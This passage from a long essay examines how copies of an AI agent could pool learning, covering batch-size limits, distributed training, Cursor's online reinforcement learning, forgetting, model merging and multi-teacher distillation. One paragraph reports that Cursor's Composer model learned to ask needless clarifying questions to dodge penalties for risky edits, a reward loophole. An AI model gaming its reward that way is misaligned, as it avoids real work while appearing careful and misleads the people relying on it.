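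This is the best human evidence for sharing weights, because copying weights passes on even a skill that nobody can describe. Copying removes the delay for anything the model could already do. For a skill that an agent picks up during a job, it only shortens the delay, because the laboratory first has to train the model on the agent's record of the job. If the record leaves out the detail that mattered, training can't recover it. But agents can log every command and every result, which is more than most scientists write in a notebook.

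Companies also struggle to spread useful practices internally. The management researcher Gabriel Szulanski analysed 271 questionnaire responses about 122 transfers of best practice in eight companies for *Exploring Internal Stickiness* (1996). He found that the main barriers were gaps in knowledge, either because the receiving unit lacked the background to use the practice or because nobody knew exactly why it worked. A difficult relationship between the two units also mattered. Managers had tended to blame poor motivation.

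Copies of one model all have the same background, and a laboratory can copy all of the model's weights without knowing which ones produce a skill. So copying should greatly shorten the delay in passing it on. But copying can't adapt a practice to a new setting. If the first agent learned to diagnose failures on one cluster of chips, its habits could mislead agents on another cluster with different common faults.

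Szulanski's result is also a reason to give less weight to the older arguments about motive. Sotala, like Shulman, expects a large gain from copies that share a goal, and cites the economist Mancur Olson's work on why members of large groups leave the effort to others. That may well matter for cooperation in general, but if motivation was not the main obstacle to passing on good practice in these companies, removing selfishness would improve learning less than giving everyone the same background would.

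The last delay is the one that software managers know best. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced staff have to stop work to train the newcomers, and somebody has to divide up the tasks again. The number of pairs who may need to talk to each other also grows quickly. With n people it is

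n(n − 1) / 2

which is 10 pairs for a team of five and 499,500 for a team of 1,000. Brooks was generalising from experience, without a controlled comparison, and he admitted that he was oversimplifying.

Copying an AI agent nearly eliminates the need to train a new team member. If the laboratory also gives the copy the context of an agent already on the project, it starts with all the project information available to that agent, which no human newcomer can do. Someone still has to divide the work, and once the copies start on different parts, each has information the others lack. Shared concepts may shorten their messages, but the copies still have to send and read them.

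Copying also leaves the order of the steps as it was. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. If a fraction f of a job can be divided among n workers, the job finishes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If f, the share of the work that can be divided, is 95%, 1,000 agents finish about 20 times as fast as one, and a million agents would be barely faster than that. Sharing lessons doesn't change f unless one of the lessons is a better way to divide the work. The computer scientist John Gustafson replied, as Sotala also does, that people with more processors usually take on a bigger problem, so the part that can be divided grows. A laboratory with 1,000 agents might test many more ideas at once if it had enough chips.

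### Papers, code and tools

Comparing a weight update with a spoken sentence leaves out much of how human researchers share their work. They write papers, publish datasets and, above all, exchange code. A person who installs a program can use a skill without learning it. Researchers can even download the weights of an open model, although this would not count as learning a trillion bits.

Suppose the first agent writes a short program that checks each batch for corruption before training begins. The other 999 agents can have it within minutes, and so could 999 human researchers. None of them needs to learn how to diagnose the failure, because the program prevents it. Sharing weights therefore adds little when a lesson can be turned into a tool.

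Sotala attributes a stronger version of this objection to Bach. In this version, companies and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, and advanced AI would make them more powerful in degree but not in kind. Sotala answers that human organisations become less efficient as they grow, that small groups inside them can take over their goals, and that they can't use the advantages of copying minds. The evidence on training and newcomers supports his last point, but it doesn't show how large the advantage would be once both sides have the same papers, code and tools.

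AI copies should have the greatest advantage in skills that people can't write down or turn into a program. Research taste is a plausible example. A scientist develops it over years of seeing which ideas work, and students often need to work beside that scientist to pick it up. If one AI had excellent taste in its weights, every copy could have it the same day. But a laboratory would first have to produce that AI, and running enough experiments to teach it may be the slow part.

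## How much faster do copies learn when they pool experience?

If good taste takes thousands of experiments to learn, a laboratory could divide those experiments among many copies and train on all the results. In a 2023 essay, Steinhardt forecast that copies of a language model in 2030 could do 2,500 human-equivalent years of this kind of learning in a day, and guessed that the figure for GPT-4 was about 125.

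### Where the 2,500 years come from

The forecast assumes a million copies, each learning for one day at human speed. A million days is about 2,740 years, which Steinhardt rounds down. He derives the figure of a million copies in two ways.

One is to count chips. A company that can train a model has enough chips to run many copies of it afterwards. The computing that trained GPT-3 could have produced about 900 billion tokens of output. Steinhardt takes people to think at about 500 tokens a minute, so this is roughly 3,400 years of thinking. Scaling it up for the training runs he expected by 2030 gives 1.8 million years, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million. If the training run lasts 1.2 years, the same chips can run

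1.8 million / 1.2 = 1.5 million

copies at human speed.

The other way is to count users. ChatGPT had about 13 million daily active users in January 2023. Steinhardt assumed that each asked for a few minutes' worth of text, for a total of about 50,000 person-days every day. With 20 times as many users, or roughly 250 million, the total would reach a million person-days.

Both methods measure time spent, not how much the model learns in that time. A company with a million employees also collects 2,740 years of experience every day, but it has no way to give all of that experience to each employee.

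A commenter on the essay objected that the copies wouldn't be doing what a person does in 2,500 years. A person looks for gaps in their knowledge, follows a topic for years and connects it with others. A chatbot answers whatever people ask, and people mostly ask for things they expect it to do well, so it gets little practice where it is weak. The commenter thought that the result might still be frighteningly capable, but that human years were the wrong unit for measuring it.

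Part of this objection applies only to learning from users. A laboratory can choose what its research agents work on, and could assign them the problems they fail most often. The rest of the objection is harder to answer. What someone does in their second year in a job depends on what they learned in the first, so a million first days aren't equivalent to 2,500 consecutive years of experience. Copies can build on lessons stored in their weights only as often as those weights are updated. We therefore need to know how many updates it takes to learn a skill, and how far extra copies can reduce that number.

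### Why a bigger batch stops helping

In each round of pooling, all the copies start with the same weights, and each attempts some tasks. They send back records of what they did, or gradients calculated from those records. A central program averages the gradients, updates the weights and sends them to every copy. Since this amounts to training on one large batch, how much extra copies help depends on how much a larger batch helps.

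Each attempt gives a noisy estimate of the gradient, the best direction to change the weights, since an agent may succeed by luck or fail despite a good approach. Averaging over more attempts reduces the noise, just as a larger sample makes a poll more accurate. With B independent attempts, the variance of the average is 1/B of the variance of a single estimate. But once the average is close to the true gradient, more attempts hardly change it.

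McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out roughly where this happens. If the size of each step is well chosen, one update improves the model by

ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B)

Here ΔL_max is the improvement that a noiseless gradient would give, and B_noise (the noise scale) measures the noise in a single example relative to the gradient. Doubling the batch size B nearly doubles the progress from each update when B is far below B_noise, but adds almost nothing when B is far above it.

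We can turn this into a trade-off between time and data. Suppose the noise scale stays constant during training. If perfect gradients would need S_min updates, real ones need

S = S_min (1 + B_noise/B)

The number of examples is E = B × S, which works out as

E = E_min (1 + B/B_noise)

where E_min = B_noise × S_min. Rearranging both equations and multiplying them gives the result that McCandlish and colleagues tested:

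(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

A laboratory can reduce the number of training updates only by using more examples. The critical batch size is E_min/S_min, where E_min is the minimum number of examples and S_min is the minimum number of updates. Training at this batch size takes twice the minimum of each.

Suppose the critical batch for some skill is 10,000 attempts, and each copy makes one attempt per round.

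| Copies | Updates (multiple of minimum) | Data (multiple of minimum) | Speed compared with one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,001 | 1.0001 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 1.1 | 909 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 2 | 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 1.1 | 11 | 9,092 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.01 | 101 | 9,902 |

Pooling is close to ideal for the 1,000 agents in our laboratory, which learn about 900 times as fast as one agent and need only a tenth more data than the minimum. Going from 10,000 copies to 100,000 makes learning 1.8 times as fast, as the number of updates needed falls from 2 to 1.1 times the minimum, but the data needed rise from 2 to 11 times the minimum. Steinhardt's million copies would learn this skill only about twice as fast as 10,000 copies.

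Pooling therefore has its own parallelization penalty, which grows with the number of copies. In the table, the λ from the takeoff models would be about 0.99 for the first 1,000 copies, 0.26 between 10,000 and 100,000, and 0.04 for the next tenfold increase. These figures describe how fast copies learn a skill, not how fast they produce research.

Steinhardt considered this limit but argued that it wouldn't matter much because batches in the millions are already routine. In language-model training, however, the size of such batches is usually measured in tokens, and a single attempt at a hard problem can take thousands of tokens. Whether his argument works depends on how large the critical batch size is for the skills that matter.

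### How large is the critical batch?

McCandlish and colleagues found noise scales ranging from 20, for a small network that learned to compress pictures of house numbers, to more than 10 million, for agents that played the team computer game Dota 2. OpenAI trained those agents with tens of thousands of games running in parallel. The one-against-one version had a lower noise scale than the full five-against-five game, probably because the full game produces a greater variety of situations. For simpler Atari games, batches of a few thousand time steps worked well.

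The critical batch also typically grew by a factor of ten or more during training, as the easy lessons ran out. McCandlish and colleagues expected it to be larger still for tasks that take a long time and rarely give a reward. Research is such a task, so far more copies might usefully pool their experience on it than on maths problems. However, a large critical batch also means that copies learn little from each attempt about how to improve. If the minimum number of updates stays the same, a skill with a critical batch 100 times larger takes 100 times as much experience to learn.

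Not all studies define the limit the same way, so their figures are only roughly comparable. The Kempner Institute's *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* defines it as the point where training needs 20% more updates than perfect scaling would predict. In tests on language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights, trained on web text, it found that the limit grows mainly with the amount of training data rather than model size.

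Reinforcement learning in language models is closer to what research agents would do. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Tencent trained an open model with 30 billion weights on competition maths. They varied the number of responses used for each update, adjusting the step size to match and keeping the number of chips fixed. They measured how much training the model needed to reach about 77% on recent competition problems.

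| Responses per update | Updates | Total responses | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 200 | 102,400 | 13.6 |
| 1,024 | 120 | 122,880 | 11.9 |
| 8,192 | 15 | 122,880 | 8.4 |
| 16,384 | 12 | 196,608 | 14.7 |
| 32,768 | 6 | 196,608 | 14.0 |

The counts are approximate because the team tested the model only at intervals, but the change above 8,192 responses is clear. Increasing the batch from 1,024 to 8,192 responses cut the number of updates to an eighth and required no extra data, which is as good as pooling can get. Beyond that, the model needed 1.6 times as much data.

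Cutting the updates from 120 to 15 reduced the hours needed by only 29%, because the same chips still had to generate the same 122,880 responses. The time saved came from running more responses at once, which uses the chips more efficiently. A laboratory with unlimited chips might do best with the largest batch, which needed six updates, the fewest in the table. With a fixed supply of chips, which is the fairer test of shared learning, adding copies to the pool saved some time up to a point, but adding more beyond that lost the saving.

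The model also learned little from each attempt. The training set had 4,853 problems, so the model needed an average of about 25 responses per problem to reach the target. A person who practised each problem 25 times would probably memorise most of the answers. Counting in "human-equivalent years" assumes that a copy thinks at human speed, but a copy may not learn as much from a year as a person would.

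The limit may be lower when developers take several training steps on each round of data before collecting more, as is common. In *Two Clocks*, Li, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a maths model with 1.5 billion weights this way, taking eight steps per round. Raising the learning rate tenfold reduced the estimated critical batch from about 9,000 responses to 2,000. A laboratory that raises the learning rate to learn faster therefore has less room to speed up by adding copies.

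Training in these experiments also collapsed if it continued too long. Developers normally use a safeguard called clipping, which ignores parts of the data once the model has moved too far from the version that produced them. Without clipping, training collapsed after roughly 30,000 to 50,000 responses with both large and small batches. A larger group of copies collects that many responses sooner, so its training would also collapse sooner. Clipping delayed the collapse by a factor of two for a small batch and four for a large one.

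*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar threshold, with performance no longer improving once batches reached about 2,048. None of these experiments trained agents to do research, but a few thousand attempts per update seem to be enough for narrow tasks with clear right answers. A million copies would supply over 100 times as many attempts.

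The extra copies could practise other skills, which is probably the best defence of Steinhardt's million copies. If all million worked on one skill, they would learn it only about twice as fast as 10,000 copies, but split into groups of 10,000, they could ideally learn a hundred skills in the time that 10,000 copies need for one. If the laboratory mixes all these skills in the same batch, the critical batch may also grow, as it did with the greater variety of the full Dota game.

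### When an attempt takes a week

The other limit on speed is the length of each attempt. Robots, for example, can't practise faster than real time. In 2016, Sergey Levine and colleagues at Google described how between 6 and 14 robot arms practised picking up objects for two months. The arms made more than 800,000 attempts, and the team trained a single network on all of them. One arm working at the same rate would have needed between one year and just over two years.

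Pooling worked for the robot arms because a grasp takes seconds, and one arm's attempt doesn't depend on what another arm has just learned. Research experiments take much longer. If a skill needs 15 updates, as in Tencent's best run, and each update waits for a full round of attempts, learning it takes 15 rounds.

| Length of one attempt | Most updates possible in a day | Time for 15 updates |
|---|---|---|
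| One minute | 1,440 | 15 minutes |
| One hour | 24 | 15 hours |
| One day | 1 | 15 days |
| One week | one every seven days | 15 weeks |

Once the batch is large enough, adding copies doesn't change the last column. If each of Steinhardt's million copies spends the day on one long task, their 2,500 years of experience produce a single update. If each task takes a minute, the day has room for 1,440 updates, and the copies can build on what they learned earlier. The reader's objection is therefore much stronger for research than for short maths problems.

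A laboratory could do better than the table suggests. It could train on partial results, such as the error curve from the first hour of an experiment, or give agents small experiments that finish quickly. The model may also learn more from a long experiment than from a short one, so it might need fewer than 15 updates to learn research skills. The laboratory could also update the model whenever some results arrive, without waiting for the slowest agents, but then much of the data would come from older versions of the model, which causes other problems.

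### Copies in different places

Pooling after every step also needs fast connections, which copies in different data centres may not have. In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced a method called DiLoCo that needs far less communication. Each group of machines starts from the same weights θ and takes a few hundred steps on its own data. Group i ends up with a change Δᵢ, and a central program averages the changes from all N groups:

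Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N) / N

It then updates θ using this average and some momentum from earlier rounds, and sends the result back to every group. With eight groups, DiLoCo matched ordinary training on a language-modelling test while communicating 500 times less. It also worked when the groups had different kinds of data.

The groups take so many separate steps that the process is no longer identical to training on one large batch, but DiLoCo shows that the difference can be harmless if the groups synchronize often enough. In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train a model with 10 billion weights on machines on three continents.

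So slow connections probably won't stop distant copies from pooling what they learn. But the groups in DiLoCo all work towards the same goal and return to common weights after a few hundred steps. Agents that have specialised for weeks are much further apart, and combining them is closer to merging.

### Products that learn from their users

Cursor has used Steinhardt's second route, learning from millions of users, since at least 2025. Its Cursor Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. Cursor trains the model using data on which suggestions people accept, and the model handles more than 400 million requests a day (Jain, 2025, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*).

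The reward is easy to follow in a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when it has at least a 25% chance of acceptance. Nobody has to program this rule, because training moves the model towards it.

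The method requires fresh data because the formula that turns rewards into a gradient assumes that the model being trained chose the actions. After each update, Cursor must therefore release the new version and watch what users do with it. In 2025 this cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours, which allows 12 to 16 updates a day. If Cursor used every request, each update would draw on 25 to 33 million requests. That is thousands of times more than the maths models needed, although users' reactions are a noisier signal than whether an answer is correct. Cursor would probably gain more from a faster cycle than from more users.

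The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before it, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes on similar requests, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The model had mostly learned when to show nothing. This is useful, because bad suggestions distract people, but it is a modest result for so much experience. If a person needed ten seconds to make each prediction (an invented figure), one day's 400 million requests would take about 127 years of non-stop practice. But there is a limit to how well anyone can do this task because, as Jain points out, sometimes there isn't enough information to know what a programmer will do next.

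Cursor's larger Composer model, which does longer coding tasks, shows similarly small gains. In a comparison with live users, Jackson and colleagues found that a retrained version's edits stayed in people's code 2.28% more often, while dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13% and delays by 10.3%. They don't report how many five-hour updates this took, so we can't calculate how fast the model learned. They say the signal is noisy enough to need large batches, which fits the theory.

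Composer also learned an unwanted habit of asking clarifying questions when an edit looked risky. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the trend and changed the reward. Without that change, Composer would have made far fewer edits. When feedback is noisy, a loophole like this may be easier to learn than a real skill.

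Most of Composer's tasks are short enough for users to react within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work longer before anybody checks the result, which would make feedback less frequent but base it on finished work. Research agents would be an extreme case of this. Cursor's record shows that frequent retraining on pooled experience can work in a real product, but the evidence comes from a task where good feedback arrives quickly and costs Cursor almost nothing.

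### What new lessons erase

Repeated retraining brings back an old problem called catastrophic forgetting. In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add one to other numbers, then to add two. It soon lost most of what it had learned about adding one.

Learning a new skill can damage an old one because a gradient reflects only the data in the current batch. If a weight helps with both skills and the batch contains only the new one, training can change the weight in a way that ruins the old skill. Pooling makes this less likely when the copies do varied work, since many skills then appear in every batch. But it doesn't protect a skill that no copy has used lately. If all 1,000 agents spend a month on faster chip code, the model they share could get worse at diagnosing corrupted data.

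The usual remedy is rehearsal, which means mixing old tasks into the new data. This takes up part of every batch, but a large group of copies can spare it. In the example above, a laboratory with 100,000 copies could put 10,000 on the new skill and 90,000 on old ones, and the new skill would still improve more than half as fast as it would with all 100,000. A small group would lose much more speed. Rehearsal also requires the laboratory to know which old skills matter and to keep suitable tasks for them.

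Another approach is to limit which weights can change. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and measured how well it still answered general questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights. When they updated only the few memory entries most relevant to the new facts, it fell by 11%, and the model learned just as much. But a laboratory that updates its model every day couldn't accept an 11% loss each time.

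Continual learning was still unsolved in late 2026. The methods described earlier, which change a model's weights during use or in a "sleep" phase, were at the research stage. Cursor has an easier job because its models do one kind of work, so it has fewer old skills to test before each release. A research laboratory could copy this approach for a narrow skill such as diagnosing failed runs. But agents that work across all of machine learning have many more skills to lose, and the laboratory would have to test each one after every update.

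## Can separately trained copies be combined into one model?

A laboratory can avoid some of this forgetting by letting copies specialise. If one group of agents trains only on failed runs and another only on chip code, neither group's training can erase what the other has learned. But the laboratory then has several models, each better than the base at one thing. To get a single model with all their skills, it can merge the specialists' weights or distil them into a new model.

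### Adding up the changes

As before, θ₀ is the base and Δᵢ is the difference between specialist i and the base. The merged weights are

θ_merged = θ₀ + α₁Δ₁ + α₂Δ₂ + … + α_NΔ_N

Each coefficient α sets how much of one specialist's change to keep. If every α is 1/N, the result is the plain average of the N models.

Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues introduced this arithmetic in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), where they call each Δ a task vector. They found that adding several task vectors to a base model made it perform well on all the tasks, sometimes better than the models fine-tuned on each one.

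Merging works poorly when two specialists need opposite changes to the same weight. Suppose separate training changes two of a model's weights as follows.

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis specialist | +0.40 | 0 |
| Chip-code specialist | −0.30 | +0.20 |
| Average (both α = 0.5) | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| Sum (both α = 1) | +0.10 | +0.20 |

Averaging leaves the first weight almost where it started. Diagnosis loses nearly all of the change it needed, and chip code gets a small change in the wrong direction. Other coefficients don't help, because the first weight changes by 0.40α₁ − 0.30α₂, which can't equal both +0.40 and −0.30.

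Training one model on both tasks might avoid the conflict. That model could leave the first weight at +0.40 and write fast chip code using a third weight that neither specialist had changed. Merging can't produce this solution because it only adds up changes that already exist. In a real model, each skill depends on many weights, so a conflict over some of them usually lowers a score without destroying the skill.

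### Why the copies need a common start

Reordering the units in a layer of a neural network, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network does. Two models trained from different random starts may therefore store the same skill in different places. Copies of one base model avoid this mismatch because fine-tuning mostly leaves the units in place.

Researchers have tried to explain why adding weights also adds skills. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) finds that the numbers computed inside a model with two task vectors added are roughly the sum of those computed inside two models with one task vector each. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard argue in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) that the crucial condition is "weight disentanglement", meaning that each change affects the model only on inputs from its own task.

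Models with a common ancestor do not always merge well. *MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes two descendants of Meta's Llama 2, one for code and one for chat, that worked much worse when merged. It attributes this to small differences in design and in how the models split text into tokens. It also reports that merging works better when the specialist models start from a model that already follows instructions, possibly because they then share more training and diverge less.

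### More models, more interference

With plain averaging, each of N specialists keeps only 1/N of its change. *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026) measured the effect of such shrinking on a single specialist, using models fine-tuned for customer support. The specialist's average score on its own public tasks was 58.1 with 70% of its change, 57.1 with 50% and 49.7 with 30%. Halving a change therefore lowers the score only slightly, but averaging four specialists leaves each with 25% of its change, and averaging 1,000 leaves 0.1%.

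Adding every change at full size causes the opposite problem. If the changes are unrelated and equally large, N of them together move the model √N times as far from the base as one does. For 1,000 agents, that is about 32 times as far, and a model with such weights has not been tested in any training run.

Averaging keeps the changes that the agents share, because these point in the same direction. But as with averaged updates, it almost entirely loses a discovery that only one agent has made.

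The customer-support study also merged several specialists. Merging four instead of three did not raise the average score, and the merged models did worse than one model fine-tuned on all the tasks. This is only a small test of how interference grows, but the result is consistent with the arithmetic.

The length of separate training also matters, but its effect depends on the merging method. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) trained specialists in five subjects from models with 0.8 to 4 billion weights. They saved versions at between 25% and 500% of the training length that gave the best result on held-out data. Plain averages got sharply worse once the specialists had trained so long that they began to fit quirks of their training examples. But methods that discard part of each specialist's weight changes worked best with specialists trained well past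 that point.

### Discarding part of each change

Fine-tuning makes many small changes that a skill doesn't need, and each one can interfere with another specialist. TIES, a method from 2023, reduces this interference in three steps. It deletes the smallest changes in each specialist, chooses the dominant direction for each weight, and averages only the changes that go in that direction. In the two-weight example, the positive change to the first weight is larger, so TIES keeps the full +0.40 and drops the −0.30. The second weight keeps its +0.20. The merged model then has every change needed for diagnosis, but it still lacks the chip-code specialist's change to the first weight.

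DARE deletes a random share of each change and enlarges the rest to compensate. Localize-and-Stitch looks for the small set of weights that matter most to each skill and transfers only those.

Deleting changes helps less as the number of specialists grows. Suppose each one keeps changes to a random 10% of the weights. With N specialists, the chance that a given change collides with at least one other is

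1 − 0.9^(N−1)

which is 10% for two specialists, 34% for five, 69% for twelve and practically 100% for 1,000. Related skills would probably collide more often than this, because they tend to use the same parts of the network.

Yifei He and colleagues compared eight merging methods. Localize-and-Stitch did consistently well, although several of the researchers had also developed it. TIES ranked in the middle, and DARE tended to rank lower. TIES and DARE also took the longest because they require trying many settings and testing each result.

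The specialists in that comparison had clearly separate subjects. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, 2025) tested models whose training overlapped or even conflicted. Most methods designed to reduce interference brought no notable improvement over the base model. This result is worrying for our laboratory, because the training of 1,000 agents that all do machine-learning research would overlap a great deal.

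### Adapters

A laboratory can also keep the skills apart. An adapter is a small add-on set of weights that changes how a model behaves while the base weights stay fixed. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021. A layer's weights form a large table W, and LoRA writes the change to that table as the product of two thin ones:

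W_new = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If B has only 16 columns and A only 16 rows, together they hold about 131,000 weights, or 128 times fewer. A thousand such adapters would take up about eight times as much space as the tables they modify, whereas 1,000 complete specialists would take up 1,000 times as much.

An agent could load the diagnosis adapter when a training run fails and switch to the chip-code adapter afterwards. The two can't interfere, because only one is active at a time. But something has to choose the right adapter, and switching doesn't help much with a problem that needs both skills at once.

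The laboratory can add two adapters together, which brings back the interference of ordinary merging. It also has to add the complete products, B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. Adding the thin tables first would give

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

and the last two terms combine half of one adapter with half of the other, which no training has made useful.

### What a merge keeps

*Command A* (2025) describes how the AI company Cohere used merging to build a commercial model with 111 billion weights. Separate teams started from the same general model and trained expert models in fields such as code, reasoning and safety. Cohere then took a weighted average of these models, choosing the coefficients by trial and error. More complex methods brought no significant gain.

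| Study | Models merged | Weights in each | Merged model compared with the specialists | Compared with one model trained on all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, small models | 5 | 2–3 billion | up to about 80% of their scores | generally worse on the trained tasks |
| He and colleagues, larger models | 5 | 8–9 billion | over 90% of their scores | generally worse on the trained tasks |
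| *Command A* | several | 111 billion | 1.8% lower on average | — |

These percentages make merging look better than it is, because they include points the base model already scored. Suppose a base model scores 50 on a test and a specialist scores 75. A merged model that scores 60 keeps 80% of the specialist's score but only 40% of the specialist's gain over the base model.

Some losses were larger than Cohere's average, and the largest were in code. On Spider, a test of writing database queries, the code expert scored 85.5 on the development questions, while the finished Command A scored 79.5, even after further training. On Bird, another database test, the finished model scored one point higher than the code expert.

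Larger models seem to merge better, perhaps because they have more room to store different skills without interference. At Cohere's scale, even large changes to the coefficients usually shifted scores by only 2–3%. A few light fine-tuning steps after the merge also raised many scores to the experts' level or above.

The teams still had to plan for merging while training the experts. Cohere left experts out of the merge one at a time to find "collisions", in which one expert made the others worse. Small differences in formatting could cause a collision, so each team mixed some data from other fields into its own training. Cohere concluded that consistency among the experts mattered more than making each one as good as possible.

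Merging took little computing, but testing each candidate on the 500 measures Cohere tracked became a significant bottleneck. A laboratory that merged its research agents every day would have the same problem, and research skills are harder to test than database queries.

### One student, several teachers

Distillation trains one model to imitate the specialists instead of doing arithmetic on their weights. In the simplest version, the specialists write the training data. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that it trained specialists from the same base in six fields, including mathematics, programming and web search, and had them write the examples for the final model. DeepSeek reports that models trained on these examples scored "only marginally below" the specialists and that further reinforcement learning closed the gap, but it gives no figures for either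 claim.

A student that only studies finished work may not learn to recover from its own mistakes, because a good teacher rarely makes them. In on-policy distillation, the student therefore attempts each problem itself, and a teacher grades every token it writes. If the student chose a token with probability p_student and the teacher would have chosen it with probability p_teacher, the grade is

log(p_teacher / p_student)

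Suppose the student must name the cause of a failed run. It gives "setting" a probability of 0.8 and "data" 0.2, while the diagnosis teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Each grade is the natural logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's, so "setting" gets −2.1 and "data" gets +1.5, and training makes the student less likely to name the setting. The grades are zero once the two models give the same probabilities.

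In distillation, a teacher model can grade every token of a student model's attempt, so a 5,000-token attempt gets 5,000 grades, whereas a pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit of information. This is why distillation can be much faster than the reinforcement learning that produced the teacher. But the grades contain only what the teacher has already learned, and they can also pass on unintended traits.

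When there are several specialist teachers, a program sends each problem to the right one. Xiaomi, the electronics company, used this method for a model with 309 billion weights. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives the model's scores on twelve tests before and after using the method. On seven of them, the best teacher was a separate specialist.

| Test | Student before | Best specialist | Student after | Share of gap closed |
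|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 104% |
| HMMT 2025 (competition maths) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 | 132% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 | 112% |
| Tau2-Bench (customer service with tools) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 | 119% |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom only | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 | 113% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 | 88% |
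| BrowseComp (difficult web searches) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 | 32% |

The last column is calculated from Xiaomi's scores. The student slightly outscored its teacher on five of these tests, perhaps partly by chance. Xiaomi also normally adds a reward for correct results, so the student can learn things its teacher didn't.

Xiaomi says the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every field, but the BrowseComp result contradicts this, because the student gained less than a third of the improvement available from the specialist. In the other five tests, the best teacher was the student's earlier version, so the goal was only to avoid getting worse. Two of those scores fell, including creative writing by 3.9 points.

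Web search is closer to research than competition maths is, since it takes many steps and each one depends on what the last one found. The poor result on web search is therefore a reason not to assume that research skill would transfer as completely as skill in maths. But it is only one result, and software repair transferred well, so it doesn't show that skills of this kind transfer badly.

### Balancing the teachers

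DeepSeek has since made this method a central part of training. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), whose larger version has 1.6 trillion weights, it distilled more than ten specialists into one student. The student minimises

L = w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + … + w_ND_N

where Dᵢ measures how far the student's probabilities are from teacher i's on the student's own attempts, and wᵢ sets that teacher's importance.

DeepSeek compares probabilities for each of the 100,000-plus possible next tokens because it found that grading only the chosen token is noisy and often makes training unstable. But *Motif 3* (2026) distilled seven specialists by grading only the chosen token, which takes less compute, so the full comparison isn't always necessary.

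Adding teachers need not increase the computing needed for each update. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes distilling twelve teachers with 250 billion weights each. Only one teacher grades each attempt, so the computing needed depends on the number of attempts, not the number of teachers. The developers kept one teacher on the chips at a time and the rest in ordinary memory.

The teachers can still interfere with each other, because all their corrections go into the same student. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested the standard method on models of three sizes. The student did no better than one taught by the best single specialist, and it gained little of the maths specialist's advantage. Feedback from the instruction-following teacher varied several times more than the maths feedback, so it dominated the updates. Reducing the strength of that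 feedback produced most of the improvement the researchers achieved.

Weighting the teachers better can produce much stronger results. The method in *Distill What You Trust* (2026) estimates which specialist to trust at each token. In tests on maths, code and following instructions, it closed 91.5% of the gap between the original student and the right specialist for each problem with one training dataset, and 98.0% with another. The best earlier method that also needed no subject labels closed about 54% in both cases.

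Recent projects also use merging and distillation together. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) merges the specialists to form the initial student, so that it starts closer to its teachers, and then distils the specialists into it. A frozen copy of the merged model serves as an extra teacher to limit forgetting. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) takes the same two steps with models that handle images as well as text. Both steps depend on the common base, which gives the models the same design and vocabulary.

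### Combining the 1,000 agents

Skills on clearly different subjects, such as diagnosing failed runs and writing chip code, should combine well. Distillation can combine them even when they need opposite changes to the same weight, since training can find new weights that support both skills. Opposite habits on the same subject are harder to combine. Suppose that when a run fails, agents on one cluster learn to suspect the data first, and agents on another learn to suspect the settings. Averaging these habits could produce a model that is wrong on both clusters. Distillation can keep both habits only if the student model can tell which cluster it is working on.

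Treating all 1,000 agents as separate teachers would also be impractical. Motif 3's developers used 512 attempts per update. At that rate, each of 1,000 teachers would grade about one attempt every two updates. The laboratory would do better to sort its agents into about ten groups by subject and pool experience within each group. Each group's specialist would then grade about 51 attempts per update. Ten is close to the number of specialists that DeepSeek and the Solar developers have distilled.

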